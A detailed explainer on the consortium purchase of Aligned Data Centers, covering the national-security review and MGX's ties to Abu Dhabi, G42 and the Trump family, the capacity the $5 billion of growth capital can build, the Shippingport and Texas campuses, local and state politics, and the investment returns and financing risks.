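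The lawyers listed in Skadden's notice include Michael Leiter, who leads the firm's national security practice and used to direct the US National Counterterrorism Center. MGX therefore probably took advice on CFIUS, though it could then have decided not to file.

The buyers also had a strong reason to file even if the rules didn't require it. CFIUS can open a review after a deal has closed, and the president can order a foreign investor to sell, but clearance removes most of that risk. Because $40 billion was at stake and the deal was conditional on regulatory approval, the consortium very likely filed and got clearance before closing. It is much harder to guess whether CFIUS imposed conditions, which would determine what MGX can learn about Aligned's tenants.

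### What could a foreign owner reach?

Aligned controls its buildings, their power and cooling, and who can enter. The tenants normally control the servers, the software and the encryption keys. MGX's stake in Aligned doesn't entitle it to enter the server halls. To gain access, it would have to work through Aligned's managers, a disloyal employee or a hacker.

Reading tenants' data this way would be difficult. Large tenants usually encrypt what they store, lock their own areas and record who enters. Someone with a technician's pass could still steal a disk or attach a device to a server, but a spy could get such a pass by taking a job at almost any data centre, without buying the company.

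Disruption would be easier. If the cooling failed for a 1.4-tonne rack drawing 120 kW, the rack would warm by roughly 10°C a minute, and its computers would have to shut down within minutes. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's advice to developers, says US data centres attract foreign adversaries because their control systems can be manipulated, they hold concentrations of sensitive data, and they contain export-controlled chips. It also cites warnings from US agencies that state-sponsored hackers are already getting into infrastructure networks to prepare for future attacks.

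An owner could help such an attacker by passing on plans of the control systems, or by pressing Aligned to buy equipment from a compromised supplier. But sabotage would damage the owner's investment, and Abu Dhabi would risk losing access to the US technology it wants. Sabotage seems plausible only if relations with Washington collapsed. A third country stealing the plans from one of the owners is a more realistic danger, and it doesn't require bad intent by MGX.

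The most likely risk is that owners learn too much about tenants. A landlord knows who occupies each building, how much power they use and how much more they have reserved. A sudden rise in an AI developer's power use could show when it has started using a new group of chips. Aligned's customers include federal agencies, so even a list of tenants by site could interest a foreign intelligence service.

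Some of this information could reach owners in ordinary board papers. MGX also has a commercial reason to want it, because it owns stakes in several AI developers that compete with others. Aligned could reduce the risk by giving its owners only combined figures for all tenants, but its reporting rules are private. In October 2025 Data Center Frontier said the deal's progress would depend partly on the buyers disclosing a clear ownership and governance framework, but they have not published one.

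### Is MGX too close to China?

The concerns about China mostly stem from MGX's ties to G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company that helped found it. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, a Republican who then chaired the House of Representatives' select committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42. He pointed to its dealings with Chinese companies, including Huawei, and feared that US technology could reach China's military through them.

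G42 replied that it had committed itself to its US partners. Its chief executive had already said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware, and its investment arm sold its stakes in Chinese companies soon afterwards. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a security agreement developed with the US and UAE governments. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser in 2025, argued that refusing to supply Gulf partners with US chips would push them towards China.

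Gallagher wrote before MGX existed, and his main worry was technology going abroad. That concern applies less strongly to this purchase because the chips in Aligned's US buildings belong to its tenants and stay in the country. Information about tenants could still pass from Aligned to MGX and then to someone else.

### Abu Dhabi's rulers and the Trump family

MGX is linked to Abu Dhabi's rulers through its chairman, the UAE's national security adviser, who is a brother of the country's president. The closing announcement describes MGX only as "a technology investment company". Even if MGX seeks a profit, as its outside investors expect, it might be unable to refuse a request from its chairman. Data Center Frontier cited foreign state money as its reason for expecting a review of the Aligned purchase.

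Another concern is MGX's business with President Trump's family. MGX used a stablecoin called USD1 to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, here one dollar. World Liberty Financial, which is affiliated with the Trump family, issues USD1. Issuers usually keep the interest on the reserves that back their coins. At 4%, reserves of $2 billion would earn $80 million a year while the coins stayed in circulation.

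On 10 July 2026, eleven days before the Aligned sale closed, the Commerce Department released a 17-page rule easing export controls on the UAE. In one sentence of the rule, the department promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX for chips and servers going there. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, attacked the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its possible security risks. The White House usually responds to such criticism by saying that Trump has no conflict of interest because his assets are in a trust managed by his children. That is a weak defense, because the president can still benefit from what the trust owns.

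Warren criticised exports to the UAE, not the Aligned sale, and there is no public evidence that the stablecoin payment influenced either decision. But the Commerce Department also sits on CFIUS, so critics could reasonably worry that a government willing to favour MGX on chips would also be lenient about Aligned. Supporters could answer that if MGX can be trusted with advanced chips in Abu Dhabi, it poses less of a risk as part-owner of buildings in Texas. CFIUS works in secret, so outsiders can't check whether it treated MGX like any other investor.

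### Does Gulf money speed up US construction?

Trump's February 2025 memorandum also calls for faster reviews of investors from allied and partner countries, provided that they keep their distance from US adversaries. In May 2025 the White House announced that the UAE had agreed to invest in, build or finance US data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The case for such investment is that Gulf states have more money than they can use at home, and the United States needs it to build quickly.

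The consortium makes a similar argument. In its closing announcement, Aligned Data Centers describes its sites as essential to "American reindustrialization and technological leadership" and promises local jobs and a broader tax base.

The officials' argument is stronger for new construction than for a takeover, so it fits the $5 billion of growth capital much better than the $40 billion purchase. MGX's share of the growth capital is not public. The UAE's commitment, as the White House described it, could also cover buying a stake in existing data centres.

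It also matters whether someone else would have provided the money. SoftBank gave up on buying Switch partly over worries about financing, so there may be few buyers for companies this large. BlackRock could perhaps have raised more from US pension funds and insurers instead, but that would probably have taken longer, and Aligned might have had to delay some projects.

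## How much capacity can the extra $5 billion build?

On its own, $5 billion would pay for about 420 MW of new data centres. If lenders covered 70% of the cost, it could support about 1.4 GW, a little over a fifth of Aligned's stated 6.4 GW. Access to power and permits may limit the company more than money does.

### What the consortium promised

Aligned Data Centers said at closing that the $5 billion would fund its "continued expansion and scale-up of AI-ready capacity". It did not define "AI-ready", which presumably means buildings with enough power and liquid cooling for dense racks. The announcement has no schedule, list of projects or breakdown of the sum between AIP, MGX and GIP. The Real Deal, citing Bloomberg, added only that the money was mainly for expanding capacity.

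Investors also usually keep committed money until the company needs it, then hand it over in instalments. There is no public sign that Aligned had received any of the $5 billion by early December 2026. Aligned bought land for a campus at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, for $223 million in July 2026, according to Baxtel's *Aligned*, a page in a data centre directory. Some of the $5 billion may have paid for it. The takeover closed the same month, but the land purchase may have come first, and Aligned could have used its own cash or credit lines.

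### From dollars to megawatts

The calculation needs the cost of building one megawatt, without the tenant's chips, and the share of that cost that lenders will fund.

In April 2026, Aligned announced Project Caprock, a 540 MW campus in Texas that it expects to bring $5 billion into the regional economy, according to w.media's *Project Caprock* (2026). That works out to $9.3 million per MW, but it is only a rough guide to construction cost, because a figure for economic benefit may leave out equipment made elsewhere or include spending unrelated to construction. In 2023, Digital Realty and Blackstone expected to spend about $14 million per MW. Lenders alone provided slightly more than that per MW for the Michigan campus leased to Oracle. An estimate of $12 million per MW is therefore reasonable, though perhaps a little low.

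Lenders would provide 70% of the capital under AIP's launch targets. They committed about 58% of Aligned's January 2025 financing, which included more than $5 billion of equity and more than $7 billion of debt commitments.

At $12 million per MW, $5 billion builds 417 MW. If lenders fund 70% of the cost and the $5 billion covers the other 30%, it supports $16.7 billion of construction, or 1,390 MW. The table shows how much the capacity depends on the cost per MW and the share lenders fund.

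| | $9.3 million per MW | $12 million per MW | $14 million per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| No borrowing ($5 billion of construction) | 540 MW | 420 MW | 360 MW |
| Lenders fund 58% ($12 billion) | 1.3 GW | 1.0 GW | 0.9 GW |
| Lenders fund 70% ($16.7 billion) | 1.8 GW | 1.4 GW | 1.2 GW |

All of these results assume that the whole $5 billion is equity, which the consortium has not confirmed.

Even the highest result would leave much of the portfolio unbuilt. If 1 GW of the 6.4 GW is already running, the remaining 5.4 GW would cost about $65 billion at $12 million per MW. If lenders provided 70% of that, the owners would need to contribute about $19 billion, almost four times the extra $5 billion they have committed.

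Aligned can build more with the same money by refinancing finished buildings and reusing the equity it gets back. If it recovered a third of its equity each time and put that into new buildings on the same terms, the $5 billion would eventually support about 2.1 GW instead of 1.4 GW. But Aligned would have to finish and lease the buildings in each round before refinancing them, so the extra capacity would take many years to appear.

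### Project Phoenix

Aligned's largest known project is in Shippingport, a borough on the Ohio River in Beaver County, near Pittsburgh. The company broke ground there in September 2026 on Project Phoenix, a planned 2 GW campus, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *A massive data center breaks ground near former coal plant campus* (2026). The site is next to Bruce Mansfield, a 2,490 MW coal-fired power station that was once the state's largest and closed in 2019. The plant left behind a developed riverfront, barge terminals and a railway, among other things, according to *Ground broken on a Rust Belt powerhouse* (2026), a column in The Alpena News. The Frontier Group, a New York company, bought the property in 2022, turned it into an industrial park and later sold Aligned the land for its campus.

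The plans show three two-storey data centres with a total floor area of 1.95 million square feet, plus a warehouse and office building. Baxtel lists 2029 as the planned year for the first data centre. Aligned has not named a tenant.

The *2025 PA Energy and Innovation Summit Fact Sheet* (2026), from the office of US Senator McCormick of Pennsylvania, puts the investment at roughly $10 billion. For 2 GW, that is $5 million per MW, less than half the cost assumed above. The floor area suggests that the $10 billion may not cover the full 2 GW. Project Caprock will have 540 MW in 1.65 million square feet. At the same density, Phoenix's three buildings would hold about 640 MW, and $10 billion would come to nearly $16 million per MW, close to what other developers pay.

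The newest AI racks need much more power per square foot, so these buildings could conceivably use 2 GW. But the $10 billion may cover only part of the campus, or the 2 GW may include power that the three buildings won't use. If Aligned builds 2 GW at $12 million per MW, Phoenix will cost $24 billion. Land accounts for only about $0.1 million per MW of that.

The campus will generate its own electricity from natural gas. In February, the borough's solicitor said that two gas-based generators would supply it at first (Troy, 2026, *Sprawling data center campus proposed next to old Bruce Mansfield power plant*). Aligned's air permit application now covers solid oxide fuel cells, fed by a new branch pipeline, and diesel generators for emergencies.

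A solid oxide fuel cell has a hot ceramic layer with air on one side and fuel on the other. Oxygen from the air picks up electrons, crosses the ceramic as charged particles and reacts with the fuel. The reaction releases the electrons, which return through an external circuit as electric current. Because nothing burns, the cells produce very little of the soot and nitrogen oxides that engines and turbines emit.

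The fuel cells still emit carbon dioxide, because the gas contains carbon. If they turned 55% of the gas's energy into electricity, running them at 2 GW all year would release roughly 6 million tonnes. That is less than half of what a coal plant would emit for the same output, but the coal plant near the site closed seven years ago, so these emissions are new for the neighbours.

The fuel cells also complicate Aligned's environmental claims. The City of Glendale's *Aligned Data Centers Breaks Ground In Glendale*, about a campus in Arizona, says that all of Aligned's power comes from renewable sources. Companies can support such a claim by buying enough certificates from wind and solar farms to match the electricity they use. Aligned could do that for the Phoenix campus too, but the campus would still run on gas.

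Frontier is separately converting the old power station to gas for up to $3.2 billion. It will have 3.6 GW of capacity and could eventually supply the data centres, according to Troy.

Pennsylvania's environmental regulator, DEP, announced at the end of October that it planned to approve the air permit, as Marcellus Drilling News' *DEP Ready to OK Gas Fuel Cells* (2026) reported. DEP held a public hearing on 3 December and had not announced a final decision by the next day, so Aligned broke ground before it had permission for its power supply. DEP's guide to data centres lists an air quality approval as the permit for building on-site power generation. Aligned can prepare the land and put up buildings without the fuel cells, but if DEP refuses the permit, Aligned would have to wait for Frontier's plant or a grid connection.

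### Other sites under way

| Site | Planned size | Progress | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Caprock, Hale County, Texas | 540 MW in six buildings | First building due in early 2027 | Not named |
| Plano, Texas (DFW-04) | 425,000 square feet | Due in 2026 | Lambda |
| Coshocton County, Ohio | 197 acres | First capacity was due in mid-2026 | Signed, not named |
| Perkins Township, Ohio | Four buildings, the first with 96 MW | Ground broken on the first building | Not named |
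| Frederick County, Maryland | 264 MW in four buildings, the first with 72 MW | Ground broken on the first building | Not named |

Caprock is the largest of these. Its first building should open about a year after the announcement, much sooner than Phoenix, so it is more likely to bring in new rent in the next year or two. The public descriptions do not include the source of its electricity.

The Coshocton site is also beside a former coal plant, Conesville. Converge Digest reported that Aligned had already secured a "foundational" tenant there and expected thousands of construction jobs and hundreds of permanent ones. It is unclear whether the first capacity arrived on time. DCD's *Aligned breaks ground on Ohio data center campus* gives the figures for the other Ohio campus, and its *Aligned breaks ground on 72MW Maryland data center in Quantum Frederick park* gives those for Maryland.

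Much less is known about Northern Virginia, one of Aligned's most important markets. Some of the six projects that secure its $2.58 billion credit line are there, and the line is for projects nearing completion, so new capacity may open soon. In Latin America, the closing announcement lists São Paulo, Querétaro and Santiago without giving sizes or dates. Aligned has also announced that ODATA will bring DeltaFlow liquid cooling to the region, which suggests that Aligned hopes to attract AI tenants there too.

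Phoenix and Caprock alone could use up the new money. Their headline costs total $15 billion, and the owners' 30% share of that would be $4.5 billion. At $12 million per MW, the two projects would cost about $30 billion, and the owners' share would be $9 billion. The $5 billion is therefore enough to start both projects, but probably not to finish them and build everywhere else too.

### Power, equipment and workers

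In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) warned that planned data centres in Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what the local grids can now support, and that not all of them will be built (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*). Some of the excess comes from duplicate requests, because developers often ask for connections at several sites and build at one. But Aligned has a lot of business in both places, so the warning probably applies to part of its 6.4 GW.

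A large campus can use as much electricity as a city. Before connecting one, the utility has to check that its power stations, lines and substations can still meet demand at the busiest hour of the year. If they can't, someone has to build more, which can take longer than building the data centre.

The IEA also named shortages of power equipment, chip packaging and memory. Large transformers are usually made to order, and buyers of big gas turbines can wait years. Fuel cells come from different factories, which may be one reason Aligned chose them for Phoenix. Shortages of packaging and memory mainly affect tenants, who could be left without computers to install in a finished building.

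To shorten the wait for a grid connection in the Pacific Northwest, Aligned is working with the energy company Calibrant on the 62-megawatt-hour battery mentioned earlier. The battery could supply 31 MW for two hours, or half that for four. Energy-Storage.news' *Calibrant to deliver BESS for Pacific Northwest data centre in ‘first-of-its-kind’ project* reports that the companies involved the regional utility from the start. They say no one in the United States has previously built a battery specifically to get a large data centre connected sooner, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Aligned Partners With Calibrant to Deploy ‘First-of-its-Kind’ On‑Site Battery Storage*.

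The battery helps only with short peaks. A battery of that size would run a 2 GW campus for less than two minutes, so it cannot replace a power station or fix an all-day electricity shortage in a region.

Building on old power station sites can also save time, because they often still have heavy transmission lines nearby and local officials have already accepted industry there. This helps explain why Aligned chose Shippingport and Coshocton. However, the number of such sites is limited, and other developers want them too. Homer City, another former coal plant in western Pennsylvania, is also due to become a gas-powered data centre campus.

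Workers may be scarce in places like Shippingport. It has no more than 100 residents by the borough's count, so almost everyone who builds Phoenix will have to travel there. Building several campuses at once also means competing with other developers for electricians and pipefitters. Offering more money can attract them, but that raises the cost per megawatt, so the $5 billion builds less capacity.

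Water is a constraint mainly in dry areas. Caprock sits above the Ogallala Aquifer, which supplies water for much of the farming on the High Plains. Caprock's closed-loop cooling is meant to avoid drawing on the aquifer, according to Converge Digest's *Aligned Data Centers Breaks Ground on 540 MW Project Caprock in Texas*. Saving water this way can use more electricity, which makes the power problem slightly worse.

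### What the neighbours say

The project met little resistance in Shippingport at first. Only four residents came to the zoning hearing in January 2026, and the borough council approved the changes Aligned needed. Michael Price, who lives near the old coal plant, told Troy that given the state of the county, "it will be good to have anything moving in". The mayor, John Erickson, was "all for" the project and its jobs, according to WPXI's *Potential data center development the topic of community event in Shippingport*.

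Other residents wanted more information, including Patricia Lamb, who asked Aligned how the electricity would work and how the project would use water. Aligned also wanted permission to exceed the borough's noise limits during round-the-clock construction, and it is unclear what the council decided. When Troy asked about cost and timing, the company answered neither question, saying only that it was working "closely and transparently" with local officials and wanted to be a great neighbour.

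Opposition grew as the project advanced. On 21 September the council approved the plan's second phase. A woman from nearby Midland told WPXI that data centres were "popping up everywhere like Dollar General stores" and asked why the area needed so many (*Neighbors express concerns as Shippingport leaders move to Phase 2*, 2026). At the December hearing, many speakers opposed the air permit, while building unions and economic development groups supported it (Jad, *As residents worry about emissions*, 2026).

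The pattern makes sense because the borough's few residents can expect jobs and probably tax revenue, but air pollution also reaches neighbouring towns, whose residents have no vote on the borough's council. The state permit gave those neighbours a chance to object. They may not be able to stop the project that way, because the regulator does not choose where projects go, according to its guide. It can limit emissions, and it can refuse a permit if the plans break its rules.

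The objection that large data centres raise electricity bills is weaker at Phoenix than at most sites. If the campus makes its own power, it won't compete with households for grid power. At full output it would use about 0.3 billion cubic feet of gas a day, less than 1% of what the region's wells produce, so it should also have little effect on gas prices. Both points would change if Aligned later bought power from Frontier's plant, which could otherwise sell that power to the public grid.

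State rules on backup generators caused a longer delay in Maryland. A campus of several hundred megawatts may have diesel generators with the combined capacity of a power station. Aligned halted its Frederick County project because of the rules. In May 2024 it said it would go ahead because the state had eased them, according to Baxtel. Its first building there is the 72 MW one in the table.

In Arizona, restrictions seem to have led Aligned to build elsewhere rather than give up. The Real Deal reported in May 2026 that the company was planning a complex in the suburbs, apparently at a logistics park in Peoria, after the city of Phoenix restricted data centres. Moving to a suburb can get a developer around a city's restrictions, but the new neighbours may raise the same objections.

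### New rules in Texas, Pennsylvania and Virginia

State policy could matter most to Aligned in Texas. In June 2026 Governor Greg Abbott recommended statewide rules for data centres, and by the start of July he was calling for a ban on new ones in rural areas. The Real Deal linked his position to worries about the state's main grid, which failed during a winter freeze in 2021.

Aligned Data Centers has publicly endorsed what it calls the governor's initiative for "responsible data center development", but that doesn't necessarily mean it supports the rural ban. Caprock is in a farming county outside the small town of Abernathy, where the ban would presumably apply. Aligned broke ground months before Abbott proposed the ban, and new rules often spare projects that have already started, but the five later buildings could be less protected from it than the first.

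The company also has commercial reasons to back regulation. Clear rules reassure lenders, and a large developer can afford batteries, generators and lawyers more easily than a small one. If a ban stopped rivals from starting new rural campuses, Aligned's existing sites would become more valuable.

Pennsylvania has chosen incentives, with Governor Josh Shapiro saying in February that his administration would fully support only data centres that meet its standards. To qualify, developers have to build or pay for new power generation, consult communities openly, hire local workers and agree to provide local benefits. Phoenix's fuel cells should satisfy the first requirement, but open consultation may be harder to demonstrate, given the complaints at Shippingport.

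In October 2026 a Virginia senator proposed a three-year moratorium on data centres across the state, according to DCD. One senator's proposal may not become law, and the details would determine whether it affected buildings that already have permits. If it passed, Aligned could move the money intended for new Virginia sites to Texas or Ohio, but customers who need computing close to their existing Virginia data centres might not use sites there.

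## What would make the purchase pay off or fail?

The purchase is likely to pay off only if Aligned builds and leases far more capacity than it had at closing. Its finished data centres probably earn too little to justify $40 billion, but new ones could earn a good return on their construction cost.

### A simple return formula

A rough way to measure the return is to divide what Aligned earns in a year by everything its owners and lenders have spent:

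yearly return = (earnings per MW × leased MW) ÷ (purchase price + cost of finishing unbuilt sites)

Earnings here are rent and other income minus running costs, before interest and tax. The $5 billion of growth capital pays for part of the construction, so it isn't a separate item.

Aligned doesn't publish its earnings, but CDC, an Australian data centre company, is a useful comparison. CDC has contracts for 1.1 GW and expects to earn A$2.2 billion a year once all of that capacity is in use, according to Sharechat's *IFT - Interim results for the period ended 30 September 2026*, an announcement by CDC's part-owner Infratil. That is A$2 million, or roughly US$1.3 million, per MW. The forecast is for the end of the 2029 financial year, according to Quartr, but CDC already earned A$339 million in the six months to September with 350 MW in use, or about A$1.9 million per MW at an annual rate.

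US figures vary more. These are yearly amounts per MW, calculated from the terms of each deal:

| Data centres | Per MW | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Realty's three in Northern Virginia | $1.8 million | Expected income after running costs |
| Applied Digital's Delta Forge 2 | $1.65 million | Average rent over 15 years |
| An 80 MW building in Virginia | $0.8 million | Base rent |
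| 13 Amazon buildings | $0.5 million | Income from "powered shells" |

The first row uses the value and rate of return in Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Digital Realty on Its Purchase of Blackstone Interest* (2026). *Applied Digital Locks In $5.2 Billion Lease* (Scott, 2026) gives the terms for the second row, and KBRA gives the terms for the third. The Amazon figure comes from secwatch.observer's *BXDC Q3 net income $15.6M; agrees $5.0B Amazon sale-leaseback* (2026), an automated summary of a company filing. That figure is too low for Aligned because it is for a powered shell, a building with a power connection that the tenant fits out, and Aligned usually supplies the cooling and backup power too.

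Aligned's average could fall between the Virginia building's $0.8 million and Digital Realty's $1.8 million. Leases signed before rents rose would lower it, while new buildings for AI should raise it. CDC works in a different market, with its own land, power and construction costs. If Aligned's stated capacity includes power for cooling, its earnings and building costs per stated megawatt would both be lower than those of a company that counts only power for computers.

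### Two illustrations

Suppose Aligned earns $1.3 million per MW and each additional MW costs $12 million to build. Suppose also that the $40 billion already covers 1.5 GW, counting both working data centres and the money Aligned had spent on unfinished ones. Because these numbers are assumptions, the results are illustrations, not forecasts.

| | Aligned finishes all 6.4 GW | Aligned stops at 4 GW |
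|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| Further building | $58.8 billion | $30 billion |
| Total cost | $98.8 billion | $70 billion |
| Yearly earnings | $8.3 billion | $5.2 billion |
| **Yearly return** | **8.4%** | **7.4%** |

The return rises with size because the buyers paid so much for the first 1.5 GW. That capacity would earn just under $2 billion a year, or 4.9% of the purchase price, while each new megawatt would earn 10.8% of its cost. Building 1.5 GW would cost $18 billion at the same $12 million per MW. On these assumptions, the buyers paid the other $22 billion mainly for the chance to build the rest, with land, power connections and staff that a newcomer would need years to assemble.

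Rent affects the returns even more than size does. The two returns would be 5.2% and 4.6% at a rent of $0.8 million per MW, and 11.7% and 10.3% at $1.8 million.

The formula also leaves out timing. Aligned could need most of a decade to build another 4.9 GW, and its owners and lenders pay for each building before it earns anything. Rents usually rise every year once a lease starts, which helps the owners.

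### How borrowing changes the result

If lenders fund part of the cost at an interest rate below the yearly return, the owners keep the difference. The next table shows what the owners would earn on their own money if lenders funded 60% of the total cost in both cases.

| Interest rate | 6.4 GW | 4 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.6% | 11.1% |
| 6.5% | 11.3% | 8.8% |
| 8% | 9.1% | 6.6% |

Macquarie's first fund to invest in Aligned targeted returns of 10–12% a year after fees. The new owners' target is private, but if it is similar, both cases look attractive at 5% interest and neither does at 8%, at least before rents rise. At 8%, borrowing would make the 4 GW case worse, because the debt would cost more than the buildings earn. Aligned has not published the interest rate on the notes it sold in July.

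The owners also expect to sell Aligned eventually, and the price will depend on the return the next buyer wants. A buyer who wanted 7% a year would pay about $119 billion for the earnings in the larger case and $74 billion in the smaller one, which is more than the company would have cost in either case. A buyer who wanted 8% would pay $104 billion or $65 billion, and the owners and lenders together would have spent $5 billion more on the 4 GW company than it was worth.

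### The case for the buyers

Large tenants sign long leases. Amazon's lease on the 13 buildings in the first table lasts 12 years, and Amazon can extend it to as many as 32. The rent rises 2.75% a year, so it will be about 35% higher by the twelfth year. Another Blackstone fund has leased out its entire $25 billion development pipeline for 15 to 20 years, according to AltsWire's *BREIT's 2025 data center development up 81% over previous year*. Aligned's lease terms are private, but it competes for the same kind of tenant.

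Aligned's existing grid connections are hard to copy, since many planned data centres are waiting for power. This puts it in a good position to negotiate with any hyperscaler that needs capacity soon.

Demand was also strong around the time the deal closed. On 23 July, two days after the consortium took over, Blackstone said it expected to lease more than three times as much capacity in 2026 as in any previous year (IREI). CDC signed contracts for 625 MW in the six months to September, more than half of its 1.1 GW total. Both companies have an interest in sounding optimistic, but CDC's signed contracts are more convincing evidence than Blackstone's forecast.

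### Empty buildings and weak tenants

Aligned has not named a tenant for Phoenix or Caprock, its two largest known projects. At the assumed costs, Aligned would lose $130 million of earnings if a 100 MW building stood empty for a year. If lenders had funded 70% of the building's cost at 6%, Aligned would still owe them about $50 million in interest for that year.

Aligned can avoid much of this by waiting for a tenant before it builds. The Phoenix land cost about 1% of what a 2 GW campus would, so Aligned could hold the site for a while without losing much. But waiting wouldn't help the buyers earn back the $40 billion they have already paid. If Aligned stopped at 2 GW, the yearly return would be only 5.7%, even if it never built an empty data centre.

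Tenants may also run into trouble after signing. Neoclouds are the most obvious concern, because their own customers often commit for much less time than a landlord wants. In August 2026 CoreWeave, a large neocloud, arranged a $2.6 billion loan that lasts about five years, backed by customer contracts that average about three years, according to *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). A neocloud with a 15-year lease on a building has to renew or replace its customer contracts over an even longer period.

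Aligned gets most of its income from hyperscalers, which are far less likely to default than neoclouds, and a well-written lease protects the landlord against delays. Oracle's leases on the Michigan campus, for example, set a fixed date for rent to begin and give the tenant few ways to end the lease or reduce the rent (KBRA). If a tenant fails anyway, the landlord still has the building and its power connection. These are good protection if one neocloud fails because of bad management, but much weaker protection if several fail because demand for AI has fallen, since replacement tenants would be hard to find.

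Such a slump could also hurt hyperscalers. In May, S&P Global (2026) reported a warning that some hyperscalers and leading AI developers may not be in this business in ten years, though all are investing as if they will be.

### When leases and loans end

A data centre can last for decades, so the owners' profit depends partly on what happens after the first lease ends. *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*, by the law firm White & Case, says a round of lease renewals and refinancings is approaching and may not be straightforward for older buildings, partly because chips are changing fast. A hall designed for 20 kW racks may not suit a tenant who wants 200 kW racks.

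Blackstone's data centre trust says that hyperscalers have historically renewed more than 90% of their leases, according to CoStar's *Blackstone launches data center REIT during AI boom*. This is encouraging, but the trust was raising money at the time, and those tenants made their decisions during a long period of growth. Renewals could increase Aligned's income where the old rent is well below today's. Aligned can replace air cooling with liquid cooling without rebuilding the hall, and tenants can use older halls for ordinary cloud services, though supplying much more power to an old site may be harder.

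Lenders can leave the risk that a tenant won't renew almost entirely to the owner. In rating the Michigan notes, KBRA assumed that rent from the original leases will repay the debt without any renewals. The project's income averages only 1.13 times its debt payments, so the owner gets 13 cents for every $1 paid to lenders. The owner's main reward is a debt-free building at the end, which is worth much less if the tenant leaves.

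Aligned expects to replace its recent borrowing within about five years, much sooner than a typical hyperscale lease ends. If interest rates were two percentage points higher by then, replacing the $1.183 billion of July notes would add $24 million a year in interest.

Failing to replace Aligned's notes could be worse. One KBRA-rated loan on an Ohio data centre requires the borrower, if it misses the expected repayment date, to give lenders all its spare cash until it has repaid them. Aligned's notes also have an "anticipated repayment date". If missing it has similar consequences, the owners could receive nothing from four well-leased campuses even if every tenant paid on time.

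Rent increases of around 3% a year would cover some of the extra interest. Higher interest rates would also make building more expensive for Aligned's rivals, so it might be able to charge more for new leases, though not for those it has already signed.

### Could the industry build too much?

Developers and their customers are spending heavily on data centres. Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* cites a Goldman Sachs forecast of $5.3 trillion in capital spending between 2025 and 2030. It also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that data centres will need more than $900 billion of financing a year by 2028, which is close to what all the companies in the S&P 500 share index spent on capital investment in 2024. If AI services don't bring in enough revenue to pay for this, Aligned could have to compete for tenants with many half-empty buildings.

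Optimists point out that shortages of power and equipment make it hard for developers to build on speculation. S&P Global reported this view, but also that the same shortages limit how fast the industry can grow. Many developers also lease out a building before they start construction.

Leasing in advance mostly moves the risk to the tenant. A hyperscaler that has leased too much would have to keep paying rent on its existing buildings but might not need another for years. Aligned's current income could therefore look healthy while its growth stopped. This may be the most serious risk to the purchase, because the buyers paid so much for buildings that Aligned has not started.

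### What changed after the closing

Shares in AI-related companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, as investors worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. Jason Boyes, chief executive of Infratil, which owns part of CDC, said in November that "tighter funding markets" and more complex regulation were making it harder for the wider industry to build, according to Sharechat.

The fall in share prices does not directly show what Aligned is worth, because Aligned has no publicly traded shares. A landlord with 15-year leases also has steadier income than the many AI-related companies that make chips, software or other products whose sales can change within months. Aligned's owners don't need to sell during a bad week, and funds usually value private companies only a few times a year.

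A long fall in share prices would probably reduce Aligned's value eventually, even if its owners' infrequent valuations were slow to show the loss. If neoclouds and AI developers can't raise money, they will lease fewer buildings, and lenders may charge Aligned more.

On 16 November Blackstone's trust, BXDC, agreed to buy about 75% of two ventures that will own the 13 Amazon buildings. The buildings are valued at $5 billion in total, so the trust's share is worth about $3.8 billion. They have 647 MW of capacity on two campuses, in northern Indiana and Mississippi. Dina reported that Amazon will pay the property taxes, insurance and upkeep. The sale was due to close by the end of the year.

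The price works out at $7.7 million per MW, almost the same as the $8 million the consortium agreed to pay for Aligned. The similarity is mostly a coincidence, because the two prices cover different things. Amazon's buildings are finished and leased, but Amazon supplies much of the equipment inside them. Much of Aligned's capacity is unbuilt, but its finished data centres include their cooling and power systems.

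BXDC's first-year income will be 7% of the purchase price, compared with a little over 6.5% in Digital Realty's June purchase. Northern Virginia is a bigger and more established market than either of Amazon's locations, which could explain the whole difference, but investors may also have become more cautious.

The sale is good evidence that investors still want leased data centres, but weaker evidence of growing demand for computing, because Amazon was also raising cash from buildings it already had. BXDC says buying from hyperscalers doubles the market open to it. If other hyperscalers sell their buildings too, Aligned's owners could face more competition when they want to sell.

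CDC's contracts are better evidence of demand, though customers signed them by the end of September, before the sharpest falls in share prices. Aligned sold its notes earlier, in July, so the strong demand for them doesn't show that it could borrow as easily now. But its owners have promised $5 billion, so it is probably better placed than many smaller developers.

### Who would bear a loss?

If the business fell in value, the owners would lose money before the lenders did. If the owners put in the reported $21 billion of equity and Aligned's debts made up the other $19 billion, a 10% fall in value would cost the owners $4 billion, or 19% of their investment. If the value fell to $15 billion, the owners would lose everything and the lenders would be $4 billion short.

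The former owners, except any who exchanged old shares for new ones, would normally be unaffected because they have already received their money.

Most of the new owners' money probably belongs to outside institutions and the state investors of Abu Dhabi, Kuwait and Singapore. The managers could lose any money they invested themselves and the performance fees they hoped to earn, but funds usually pay them an annual fee even when an investment does badly.

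Pension savers may be exposed through these funds, though no pension fund has said publicly how much of Aligned it owns. A loss would probably have little effect on any one saver. A $100 billion pension fund with $200 million in Aligned would lose 0.2% of its assets if the investment became worthless. Savers with individual accounts would have slightly less to retire on, while a fund that promises fixed pensions would have to make up the shortfall from other investments or higher contributions.

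Pension funds also lend to Aligned. They and insurers helped finance its $2.58 billion credit line, so some institutions could be exposed twice, as lenders to Aligned and as investors in its owners. Aligned said insurers could treat the credit line like an investment-grade loan when calculating how much capital to hold against losses.

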